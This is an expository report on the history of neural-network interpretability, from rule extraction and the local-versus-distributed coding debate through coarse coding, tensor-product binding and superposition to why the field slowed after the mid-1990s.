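Zhou cites a 1996 result by Mostefa Golea that extracting rules, whether from a trained network or directly from the data, is in many cases NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Even checking a rule can be hard. Units that behave like switches can compute AND, OR and NOT, so someone can build a network whose output is on exactly when a given logical formula is true. Checking the rule "the output is always off" for that network means finding out whether any combination of inputs makes the formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. For a single unit, however, checking a rule takes only one sum, as Craven's example showed.

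Golea's result concerns how hard rules are to find and does not determine how long they will be, since difficulty and length can vary separately. For example, a single unit with 21 equal weights and a suitable threshold computes "at least 11 of 21". A computer can check any proposed rule for this unit instantly, but expressing the function as ordinary if-then rules requires 352,716 of them, one for each group of eleven inputs. The M-of-N form needs only one rule.

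The length of the extracted rules depends on the language they are written in. In the second MONK's problem, an example is positive if exactly two of six conditions are true. Describing this takes 15 ordinary rules with six conditions each, or a single rule with two M-of-N clauses, "at least two and not at least three". Describing whether an odd number of 20 inputs are on takes 524,288 ordinary rules, though a network can compute it with 20 hidden units and a person can understand it immediately when it is stated in English. A richer language makes the description shorter, but readers have to understand the language too.

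No language can describe every function briefly. Twenty on-off inputs have about a million combinations, and each could have either answer, so most of the possible functions need descriptions of about a million bits in any language. A trained network is a special case because its weights already describe it completely, but there may be no shorter faithful description. Thrun drew this conclusion after the robot arm experiment, writing that "Neural networks are their own best description", and he doubted that any method would turn arbitrary networks into short and accurate rules.

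Despite both arguments, a particular trained network may have a short description, depending on what it has learned and how closely the description has to match it. Four questions were enough to predict nine out of ten of the elevator controller's decisions, but 10,000 rules did not cover the robot arm's positions. An analyst can also accept a description that is faithful only for the inputs that occur in practice, as Craven and Shavlik did by measuring fidelity on test examples. Such a description is often much shorter, but it may not cover a rare input that matters.

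### From surrogate models to rules for transformers

TREPAN's trees are what researchers in explainable AI now call surrogates, simple models that imitate complicated ones. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin avoided much of the problem of length with LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to the answers, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula may include just a few words in a document or a few regions of an image. It is short because it describes the model only near one input, so a user cannot assume that it applies to other inputs.

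Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that surrogates are a poor basis for important decisions in medicine or criminal justice, because a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other would sometimes be wrong about what the model does. She recommended building understandable models from the start. In Zhou's terms, this removes the need to extract rules for a network, but it does not help people understand a network already in use.

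In 2023 Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen continued the attempt to read rules from a network's internal parts. They trained transformers whose parts could exchange only discrete values, then converted them automatically into Python programs. Like Das and Mozer's recurrent networks with discrete states, these transformers are readable because of how the researchers trained them, so the method does not apply to an ordinary language model.

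Two projects from 2024 extracted descriptions of networks after ordinary training. Yihao Zhang, Zeming Wei and Meng Sun used Angluin's algorithm, which Weiss and her colleagues had applied to recurrent networks, to extract finite-state machines from transformers trained on formal languages. Eric Michaud and his colleagues simplified small recurrent networks and converted them into Python code. Their method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed to solve. All of these networks had learned tasks with short exact solutions, so extraction was much more likely to succeed on them than on a model of ordinary text.

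In 2025 Friedman, Chen and two colleagues extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text, to describe the features that sparse autoencoders had found in its attention layers. The simplest kind of rule has the form "if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is 'speaks', make 'English' more likely". About 100 of these simple rules described most features well. Another kind depends on certain words being absent, so that the word "Montreal" can block the prediction. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had rules of this kind, which analysts can easily miss if they look only at texts that activate a feature.

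A hundred rules may be manageable for one feature, but at that rate ten thousand features would have a million rules. The rules are also readable only if the features are meaningful, just as Towell and Shavlik's rules depended on the names of their hidden units. Towell and Shavlik could take those names from a biology textbook, but an analyst names GPT-2's features by reading examples.

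## Local against distributed representation

Unit-by-unit rule extraction requires single hidden units to mean something, and connectionists disagreed about whether to expect this. Some favoured local codes, which give each concept its own unit or a few copies of that unit. Others favoured distributed codes, which represent concepts as patterns over shared units. Supporters of local codes could cite recordings from real neurons, and supporters of distributed codes could cite calculations of how much a fixed number of units can represent.

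### A unit for each concept

The vision scientist Horace Barlow gave the local position its best-known statement in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), as five "dogmas" that he worded incautiously so that people could test them. The first is that describing the signals each nerve cell sends to other cells, and its responses to theirs, is enough to understand how the nervous system functions. In a passage quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Barlow attributes perception to the activity of "a rather small number of neurons" in a very large, mostly silent population. He thought each active high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as the events that a word symbolises.

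David Marr, another vision scientist, agreed that nothing else in the brain is watching the cells. But he objected that the first dogma leaves out the theory of what the cells are computing, in a passage reproduced on The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* page. Other critics used a caricature, the "grandmother cell", which responds only to one's grandmother. Gross's *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* traces the name to a parable that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told in the late 1960s.

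Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, brought local representation into connectionism in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), where a unit typically stands for one value of one property. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, describes such a network, which helps to choose a wine. Anyone can trace how it reaches its answer. A linking unit joins "ham", "has taste" and "salty", and comes on when two of the three are on, so turning on "ham" and "has taste" turns on "salty". The same kind of link can identify a salty, pink food as ham.

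Local codes also need fewer connections. If 1,000 units represent a concept that has to affect 50 other units, linking them directly takes 50,000 connections, but going through one intermediate unit takes only 1,050.

A familiar objection to local codes is that about 100,000 neurons die every day. Feldman replied that this is only a millionth of the total, and that a brain could keep three or five copies of each unit. At that rate of loss, a person loses about 2.6% of their neurons in seventy years, so the chance of losing all five copies of a unit is about one in a hundred million.

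He took more seriously the objection that the brain has too few neurons. The visual system registers at least six properties at each point, including orientation, colour and depth. If each property has ten values, there are a million combinations, and a unit for every combination at each of a million points would take 10¹² units. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, which comes from the same school, also concedes that no network could have a separate unit for every visual percept at every location.

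Feldman proposed making each unit respond precisely to one property and coarsely to the others. With six properties of ten values each, dividing the coarse properties into two broad ranges reduces the number of units needed at each point from a million to 6 × 10 × 2⁵ = 1,920. He rejected both using one neuron per concept and having every unit help represent every concept, and estimated that a concept takes between 3 and 100 units. He also complained that people used "distributed" for anything from two units sharing a concept to an entire network doing so, and that the term was no longer useful.

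### Patterns over shared units

In *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the 1986 PDP book, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart assumed that the brain has separate modules for very different things, such as visual images and sentences, with distributed codes inside each module. A concept therefore need not involve every unit in the brain. They presented these codes as a way of implementing more abstract schemes, such as semantic networks, rather than as a rival to them.

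Proponents of distributed codes argued mainly that such codes generalise without an added mechanism. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Many units are active in both the chimpanzee and the gorilla patterns, so the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the change in the connections of the units that all apes share, and the knowledge remains only in the connections of the units that distinguish chimpanzees. In a local network, a change to the chimpanzee unit's connections would not affect gorillas unless the designer added a process to spread it.

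New concepts are also easier to add to a distributed network, because small changes to existing weights are enough to make a new pattern stable. A local network needs a spare unit with the right connections. In a collection of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit connects to a particular set of six is only one in a million. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes a model in which the same weights store both particular experiences and what those experiences have in common.

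### Coarse coding

Suppose a network has to represent the position of a dot on a square, and each unit comes on when the dot is inside its own circular zone. Hinton and his co-authors also found that, surprisingly, large, overlapping zones represent the position more accurately than small ones. Using such large, overlapping zones is called coarse coding.

They define accuracy as the number of different patterns of activity that appear as the dot moves along a straight line. The pattern changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. Let the square have sides of length 1, and let n zones of radius r have their centres scattered evenly over it. A line across the square passes through every zone whose centre is within r of the line. Those centres lie in a strip of width 2r, which contains about 2rn of them. The dot crosses the edge of each zone twice, so the accuracy is

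a ≈ 4nr

With 1,000 units and a radius of 0.05, the dot passes through about 200 distinguishable positions, and doubling the radius to 0.1 raises this to about 400. If the units instead covered non-overlapping square tiles, there would be only about 32 tiles along each side.

In a space of k dimensions, the strip becomes a tube around the line, and its cross-section grows with the radius to the power k − 1:

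a ∝ n·r^(k−1)

An edge in three-dimensional space, with its position, orientation and end point, has six dimensions, so doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. The combination of active units becomes much more specific even though each unit becomes less so. The large receptive fields in the visual cortex may therefore help to locate a feature precisely, rather than being a step towards recognising an object wherever it appears, as researchers often suppose.

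Lecture slides from the University of Toronto present the same idea with square cells. Divide a surface into 9 × 9 fine cells, with the columns and rows numbered from 0 to 8. A local code needs 81 units. Now cover the surface with an array of coarse cells, each three fine cells wide, and add two more such arrays, shifted diagonally by one and two fine cells. Each array has about nine cells, so there are 27 units, ignoring the extra ones needed at the edges. A dot in column 5, row 2 turns on one unit in each array:

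| Array | Columns covered | Rows covered |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | 3–5 | 0–2 |
| Shifted by one | 4–6 | 1–3 |
| Shifted by two | 5–7 | 2–4 |

Only column 5 and row 2 appear in all three ranges, so the three coarse units together identify the exact cell. In one dimension, this method saves no units, because the three arrays need as many units as there are fine cells.

### Two items at once

If there is a second dot in column 7, row 4, the two dots share a coarse cell in the array shifted by two, so only five units are on, including all three units for column 6, row 3, where there is no dot. This pattern is identical to the pattern for three dots in a diagonal row, so no later stage of the network could distinguish them. Feldman called such false items "ghosts". Hinton and his co-authors gave a rule of thumb for avoiding them: a unit's field should be no wider than the usual distance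 between items present at the same time. They wrote that coarse coding works only if the features are "relatively sparse".

The problem is worse in a network that codes columns and rows with separate units. Dots at (2, 7) and (5, 1) turn on the column units 2 and 5 and the row units 7 and 1, and so do dots at (2, 1) and (5, 7). The units represent all the values but not which belong together, which Hinton and his co-authors call the binding problem. In 1986 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named the general difficulty the "superposition catastrophe", in which two patterns active at once in the same units may be impossible to separate.

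A calculation in the PDP chapter shows when sharing is safe. Between the units for a word's letters and those for its features of meaning is a layer of "word-set" units, each of which comes on for any of w words. Every word turns on u of them. A feature of meaning comes on only if every active word-set unit supports it, and a unit supports any feature that belongs to at least one of its words. Let p be the fraction of words that have a given feature. The chance that a particular set contains no other word with that feature is (1 − p)^(w−1), so the chance that a wrong feature comes on is

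f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

Suppose that each unit serves 40 words and each word uses 20 units, so there are twice as many words as units. If 1% of words have each feature, the probability f that a word activates a given feature it lacks is about 2 in 10 billion. If 10% do, f is 72% and the code is useless. Hinton and his co-authors concluded that shared units cause few errors when the features of meaning are sparse.

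They also trained a network that links 20 strings of letters to arbitrary meanings through 20 shared units, and it was right 99.9% of the time. When they removed one shared unit at a time, it made only 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words, and 83 of these errors were the exact meaning of a different word. After they damaged the weights with noise, retraining the network on some of the words also improved its performance on the others. They regarded this recovery as a sign of a distributed code, since a network with a unit for each word would not be expected to show it.

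Feldman saw a similar calculation by David Willshaw as support for his own side. According to the calculation, each concept should turn on only about 20 of a network's million shared units to avoid confusion. Feldman thought this was suspiciously close to a compact code with some redundancy. The two sides differed little on how many units should be active.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on constituents

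Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought that the debate over how many units represent a concept missed a more basic problem. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they began by observing that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Classical theories, in which the mind manipulates sentence-like symbols, explain this easily. Both thoughts contain the same parts (John, Mary and loving) in a different arrangement, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.

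They argued that activity patterns have no parts in this sense. A network can have a unit for "A and B" that excites units for "A" and for "B", but the unit for the whole does not contain the others. A designer could just as easily leave out one of the links, so that the network infers A from "A and B and C" but not from "A and B". Adding the patterns for John, loves and Mary gives the same total for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Separate units for "John as lover" and "John as loved" have no more in common than any other two units, and a network could have one without the other.

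Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if networks lack constituent structure, they cannot explain systematic thought, and if they have it, connectionism only describes how a brain might implement the classical theory. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had already accepted something close to the second option in 1986, but they held that implementation matters because it produces abilities, such as automatic generalisation, that the abstract theory would have to assume. They had also proposed that the pattern representing a part should depend on its role in the whole, but gave no general formula.

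### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky gave a formula for binding items, or fillers, to roles in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990). Each filler and each role has an activation vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network uses a grid with one unit for each pair of numbers, one from the filler's vector and one from the role's, and sets each unit to the product of its pair. Smolensky writes this as f ⊗ r. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of its bindings.

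A small invented case has two numbers per vector:

John = (1, 1), Mary = (1, −1), lover = (0.6, 0.8), loved = (0.8, −0.6)

The grid has four units, labelled here by which filler number (f) and role number (r) they multiply:

| | f₁r₁ | f₁r₂ | f₂r₁ | f₂r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mary ⊗ loved | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
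| Mary loves John | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

Adding the bare vectors for John and Mary would give (2, 0) for both thoughts, but the sums of bindings differ. To find out who the lover is, the network multiplies the grid by the lover vector:

1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1

−0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1

The result is (1, 1), which is John. Multiplying by the vector for "loved" gives (1, −1), which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. If their dot product were 0.2, the first answer would be John plus a fifth of Mary, (1.2, 0.8). A network can have only as many perpendicular roles as it has role units, so adding more roles brings back interference in a milder form.

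The grid also grows quickly. With 100 filler units and ten role units, it has 1,000 units, and each further level of embedding multiplies the number by ten.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). In a classical system, a complex symbol cannot be present unless its parts are. In Smolensky's network, only the sum is present, and none of the four units above carries the vector for John. They argued that the parts exist only in the analyst's decomposition and so cannot cause anything. They also objected that a designer could build a tensor product network that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but they wanted a theory that explains why minds must be systematic.

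The complaint about causes can be tested, though neither side did so. An experimenter could subtract John ⊗ lover from the grid, add Bill ⊗ lover, and check whether the network's answers change from John to Bill and otherwise stay the same. If they did, the component would be as real a cause as any that experimenters find in a network. The test would not answer the complaint about necessity, which concerns what the theory rules out rather than what a given network does.

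In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), Tom McCoy, Tal Linzen and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether training produces such structure. They fitted sums of filler–role bindings to the hidden vectors of recurrent networks that had learned to reproduce sequences of digits, and the fit was very close. But for four models trained on ordinary sentences, a sum of word vectors that ignored order fitted nearly as well as the bindings did. Those models had apparently learned rather little of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

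### Bands in hidden units

The experiments on trained networks did not all favour distributed codes. Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues found surprisingly readable units in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995). Their networks used "value units", whose activity is highest when the total input x is at a preferred value μ and falls off on both sides:

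y = e^(−π(x − μ)²)

Berkeley and his colleagues trained a network to classify short logical arguments by type and validity. For each hidden unit, they plotted one dot per argument at the unit's activity level, shifting the dots up or down at random so that they would not overlap. In many units, the dots fell into narrow bands separated by gaps. The researchers then looked for properties that all the arguments in a band shared, such as a particular connective.

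A single value unit shows how a band can have a meaning. With two on-off inputs, weights of 1 and μ = 1, the unit's activity is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0.04 when both are on or both are off. The upper band therefore means "the inputs differ" and the lower band means "the inputs are the same". The unit computes exclusive-or, which a single logistic unit cannot do.

Some banding follows from arithmetic, since a unit whose weights are near zero for all but two on-off inputs can have only about four levels of activity. Berkeley and his colleagues discovered that training produced such units in a network that most people expected to be disorderly. The bands do not make the code local, because one unit with four bands takes part in four different distinctions. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, connected such networks with coarse coding, in which a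 unit's activity is informative only in combination with that of others. In 2004 Berkeley and Cengiz Gunay applied the analysis to networks of ordinary S-shaped units.

### Selective units and short-term memory

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued that the need to hold several items at once favours local codes. If a network represents words only by units for letters in particular positions, remembering "bat" and "pig" together activates b and p in first place, a and i in second, and t and g in third. "Bag" and "pit" would activate the same six units, and so would "big" and "pat". Having one unit for each word would remove the ambiguity.

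Bowers, Ivan Vankov and colleagues tested this idea in *Neural Networks Learn Highly Selective Representations in Order to Overcome the Superposition Catastrophe* (2014). They trained recurrent networks to store and recall words. Networks that had to keep several words active over the same units developed hidden units that responded to a single letter or word, and the more words they had to hold, the more such units they developed. Bowers and his colleagues suggested that the need to keep several items active at once might also explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective.

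The experiment tests the pressure well because it varied the load but not the kind of network. It does not show that a unit for each word is the only way to avoid the catastrophe. Units for pairs of neighbouring letters would also separate the lists above, since "ba" occurs only in the list with "bag" and "at" only in the list with "pat", and each unit would serve many words. A unit for each word is practical with a small vocabulary, but may not be for the tens of thousands of words that a person knows. In NETtalk, which read one word at a time, most units took part in several regularities.

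### What counts as a local code

Bowers had started a wider argument with *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009). He reviewed decades of recordings from single neurons and concluded that they fit local codes better than the distributed codes of PDP models. The argument depends on a definition of local coding, which *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes. In a local code, a unit codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and an observer can interpret its output by itself. A unit for "dog" may still respond weakly to the similar word "dot", but on Bowers's view that response plays no part in coding "dot".

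In their 2010 reply, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, David Plaut and McClelland objected that Bowers had too narrow a view of distributed codes. A distributed code can be sparse, with each neuron responding to very few things, so selective neurons are not evidence against distributed coding. They also saw a more fundamental gap in the local theory, which did not specify when a unit forms. A person might have a unit for their grandmother, but it is unclear whether they would also have one for her kitchen, her voice or her younger self.

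The definition is hard to apply even in a network with a labelled unit for each word. McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 reading model had such units, and it recognised letters more easily in pronounceable non-words, such as "mave", than in isolation, because the units for several similar words became partly active and together supported the right letters. James Anderson and Hinton described this as a distributed representation of the non-word. Feldman preferred to call it a property of the whole network rather than postulate an extra representation. They agreed on what the model did, and whether they called it "local" or "distributed" depended on whether they counted the units' partial activity as representing anything.

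Recordings can test only half of Bowers's definition. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in patients' temporal lobes that responded to very different pictures of one person, most famously the actress Jennifer Aniston. The patients saw only a small number of people and objects, and in 2008 the researchers estimated that such a neuron would probably respond to between 50 and 150 of the 10,000 or more things that an adult recognises. That would make it part of a sparse code rather than a grandmother cell. To test the other half of the definition, that a unit does not help represent anything else, researchers have to remove or change the unit and test recognition of everything else. They can do that in an artificial network but hardly in a person.

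The debate continues in neuroscience. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea and criticises Bowers for arguing from what is merely possible. Roy (2020), in a commentary on her article, disputed that the idea had failed.

### Five features in two dimensions

The same problem returned in the study of large language models, where single units often respond to several unrelated things. Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. They tested the idea on a very small network that compresses a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then reconstructs it:

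h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is usually zero, and its sparsity is how often it is zero. Some features also count for more in the error than others.

How the network represented five features with two hidden units depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

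An idealised version, with weights worked out by hand, shows what the pentagon costs. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.309. Vectors of length 1.203 and a bias of −0.447 reproduce any single on-off feature exactly, because the bias cancels the interference from the neighbours. Two features at once cause trouble:

| Features on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
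|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features and outputs the one between them, the same kind of error as the false dot in the coarse code. If each feature is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together on only 8% of inputs. But if each is active half the time, that rises to 81%, and ignoring three features works better.

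The PDP chapter had already described shared units, interference and the condition that makes sharing safe. By its formula, the rate of wrong features of meaning falls from 72% to almost nothing as those features become sparse. Hinton and his co-authors calculated what a shared code could do, while Elhage and his colleagues studied which code training produces. As they varied a feature's sparsity and importance, the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring the feature, giving it its own dimension, and making it share, and they called these switches phase changes. When the features were equally important, their directions formed regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Nobody in the 1980s had predicted the shapes or the sudden switches. A version without the ReLU did not use superposition, because it could not filter out the interference.

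### Composition and superposition

Olah argued in a 2023 note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, that the term "distributed representation" covers two different ideas. In composition, an item is represented as a combination of independent features. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe about a million items, and a network can apply what it learns about one feature to every item with that feature. In superposition, many features share dimensions only because they seldom occur together, and the sharing has no meaning.

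Hinton's family-tree network is mainly an example of composition, since a person's pattern combines features such as nationality, generation and branch. Generalisation from chimpanzees to gorillas also comes from composition. The word-set units in the PDP chapter are closer to superposition when the sets are arbitrary, and superposition gives that layer its capacity. Olah argued that composition and superposition are in tension, because composition makes many features active at once, which is when superposition produces the most interference.

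A suitable change of axes would reveal every feature in a layer that uses only composition, because such a layer has no more features than dimensions. A layer that also uses superposition has more features than dimensions, so no set of axes can reveal them all. Analysts therefore search for them with a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary has more entries than the layer has dimensions.

By 2025 most researchers in mechanistic interpretability took superposition as a working assumption, but the evidence from large models was mostly indirect. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore gave some of the most quantitative support in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). If a network packs many features into m dimensions, the average squared overlap between their directions is about 1/m, so interference should halve when the width doubles. They found overlaps of this size in four families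 of open language models and linked them to the smaller errors of larger models. But the features they measured were the vectors models use to score possible next words or word fragments. Models have far more of these vectors than dimensions by design, so the result does not show that abstract features in the middle layers are packed in the same way.

Other results suggest that describing representations as a list of separate directions is too simple. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a few dimensions of its activation space. Each of the sparse features the researchers found responds to a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, much like the zones in coarse coding. An analyst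 who listed these features as separate concepts would miss the single quantity they encode together.

The perpendicular directions that Shai and colleagues found in 2026 are a case of composition without superposition, although those transformers had enough dimensions that features did not need to share them. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, nearly random directions succeeded. This is stronger evidence against the current method of finding features in superposition than against superposition itself, which could be real even if nobody can yet recover the features. But it also means that the features found so far are not strong evidence for superposition.

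## Why the work receded after the mid-1990s

Most of the methods described so far were developed between 1986 and 1996. After that, new ones appeared less often, and when researchers began to look inside deep networks in the 2010s, they largely started over. The usual explanations for the gap are plausible, but few people have tested them, and some apply only to engineers or only to psychologists.

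### How much of it stopped

Connectionist models remained in wide use after the mid-1990s. The psychologist Christopher Green, a critic of connectionism, began *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998) by observing that such models were "all the rage now". In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001), he called them the dominant method of cognitive science in the 1990s. Seidenberg's *Connectionist Models of Reading* (2007) described them as extensively used to study how children learn to read, how adults read and what goes wrong in dyslexia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many researchers now use connectionist techniques but few call themselves connectionists, and it treats this as a sign of success.

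The decline is better documented for methods of analysis, though mainly for the extraction of state machines from recurrent networks. Jacobsson's review of that work found little progress since the early 1990s. Because this is an expert's judgement of one speciality rather than a count of papers, the size of the overall decline is uncertain.

Some of the work that continued was better than what came before it. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman had analysed two networks that learned to count a's and b's. In *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses* (2003), Bodén and Blair trained about 1,200 second-order networks on the same language, with up to ten a's per string, and about 150 learned it. Roughly 80% of these used the mechanism already known from simple recurrent networks, in which the state jumps from one side of each fixed point to the other. In the 60 of them that Bodén and Blair measured,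 each a multiplied the distance from the fixed point by 0.68 on average, and each b by 1.42. The product of the two rates averaged 0.96, close to the 1 that exact counting requires.

About 15% of the successful networks used a mechanism that researchers had not seen in simple recurrent networks. The state spiralled inwards during the a's and unwound in the opposite direction during the b's. This works only if the rotation on each b matches the rotation on each a, and in 20 such networks the two angles differed by an average of 0.03 radians (less than 2 degrees). With so many networks, Bodén and Blair could measure how often training produced each mechanism, which is impossible with one or two examples.

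State-machine extraction also moved to larger networks. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici analysed a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in a language of 30 words. The connections between the recurrent units were random and fixed, and training changed only the later layers. In the training sentences, women and girls appeared only as subjects and men and boys only as objects. The network still made grammatical predictions when these roles were reversed, which answers the kind of doubt Hadley had raised about Elman's networks.

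Jacobsson and his colleagues ran 200 of these reversed sentences through the network and extracted a machine with five states. It was easy to read, but after "woman" it sometimes predicted the end of a sentence where the network never did. They had to refine it to seven states to remove such mistakes.

Paccanaro and Hinton extended their relational method from family trees to arithmetic. They gave it facts such as "7, add 2, 9" for the numbers 1 to 50 and nine operations, from subtracting 4 to adding 4. After training on 143 of the 430 facts, it completed all 430 correctly. Using two numbers to represent each integer, it arranged the integers along a spiral, with the smallest near the centre. A single matrix can rotate and stretch all the points, moving many of them the same number of places along a suitable spiral. Because the representation had only two dimensions, a reader could also see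 the whole solution. Research on semantic memory continued too, with Rogers and McClelland studying Rumelhart's network.

### Which inputs matter

Ecologists and engineers kept analysing networks throughout this period, but they asked a narrower question. Someone who predicts fish numbers from the depth, speed and temperature of a stream wants to know which of these matters most, and may not care what the hidden units represent. In 1991 G. David Garson proposed a way to answer this from the weights. For each hidden unit, the method takes the size of the outgoing weight and divides it among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their weights into that unit. It then adds up each input's shares. In symbols, with wᵢⱼ the weight from input i to hidden unit j and vⱼ the weight from there to the output, the importance of input i is proportional to

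Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ|wₖⱼ|

The method ignores signs, and this can make it badly wrong. Suppose input A has a weight of 2 to each of two hidden units, input B has weights of 1 and −1, and the hidden units have weights of 3 and −3 to the output. Garson's method gives A an importance of 67% and B 33%. But A's two effects cancel if the hidden units stay on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve:

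A: 2 × 3 + 2 × (−3) = 0

B: 1 × 3 + (−1) × (−3) = 6

In 2004 Julian Olden, Michael Joy and Russell Death compared methods on simulated data for which they knew the correct ranking, and recommended this signed sum over Garson's method. However, the signed sum fails on the hand-built exclusive-or network from the beginning of this report. Each input has a weight of 10 to both hidden units, whose weights to the output are 10 and −10, so the signed sum is 0 for both inputs even though the output depends only on them.

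A third approach calculates the derivative of the output with respect to each input, for every example. In 2003, Muriel Gevrey, Ioannis Dimopoulos and Sovan Lek compared seven methods, including this one and Garson's, on a network that predicted the density of trout nests from features of the stream. They found the derivatives the most useful, because these show how an input's effect varies as well as its overall size. Applied researchers were therefore still debating methods when other kinds of analysis had slowed, but their results revealed little about hidden representations.

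### Other models and better scores

The most common explanation for the decline is that machine learning moved to other models, which left fewer networks to explain. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the modern form of the support vector machine in 1995. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, it decides by the sign of

Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

Here K measures the similarity between the new input x and a stored training example xᵢ, yᵢ is that example's label, and αᵢ is its learned importance, which is zero for most examples. The classifier is therefore a weighted vote of a few stored examples. Training always reaches the same optimum, whereas a network may reach a different solution from each random start. The classifier also has no trained hidden layer, so there are no learned hidden units to interpret.

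The shift to support vector machines is well documented, but its effect on interpretation is largely conjecture. An effect is most plausible among engineers, who wanted the best available classifier. Psychologists had no similar reason to switch, since they used networks to model how people learn. Some specialists in rule extraction continued their work on the new models. Joachim Diederich, who co-wrote the 1995 survey of rule extraction, edited a book on extracting rules from support vector machines in 2008.

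Anyone who needed an understandable classifier could also avoid networks altogether. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a chapter for a university course, describes this as the field's first response to the problem. Researchers set aside models such as neural networks in favour of decision trees, and of additive models that give each input its own curve and sum the results. Rule extraction competed with these methods to provide understandable classifiers, and the number of rules needed to match a network closely could grow enormously. Researchers had documented that difficulty by the mid-1990s, but there is no record of how many gave up because of it.

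Bau adds that by the late 1990s, as data sets grew, some opaque methods scaled better than the readable ones. In language modelling, for example, advocates of decision trees reported that the trees performed worse than models that count short sequences of words. This supports the idea that researchers pursued accuracy at the expense of insight, but the evidence concerns trees, not the analysis of hidden layers. Shared benchmarks may have had the same effect on network research, since finding out what a hidden unit does rarely improves a test score. This is a reasonable guess, but there is no direct evidence for it from the 1990s.

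### Is a working network a theory?

Cognitive scientists raised a more fundamental doubt. Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, though it may help researchers develop a theory. He discussed a network by Mark Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) that learned to pronounce one-syllable English words and reproduced many findings about how quickly people read them aloud.

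A theory of reading has to specify what readers know about spelling and sound, and how they use it. Someone writing a conventional program has to decide this in advance, so the program expresses a theory and running it tests the theory. With backpropagation, the researcher chooses the layers, the codes and the training words, and the computer finds the weights. The researcher can therefore build a machine that reads like a person and still not know how it reads.

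General principles are not enough to explain a network's behaviour, because many different networks store knowledge in distributed form and use one mechanism for regular and irregular words, yet do not all behave alike. A network may also succeed because of something the theory does not mention, such as the learning rule or the number of hidden units. Until an analyst has worked out which properties produce the behaviour, a match with human data does not favour one explanation over another.

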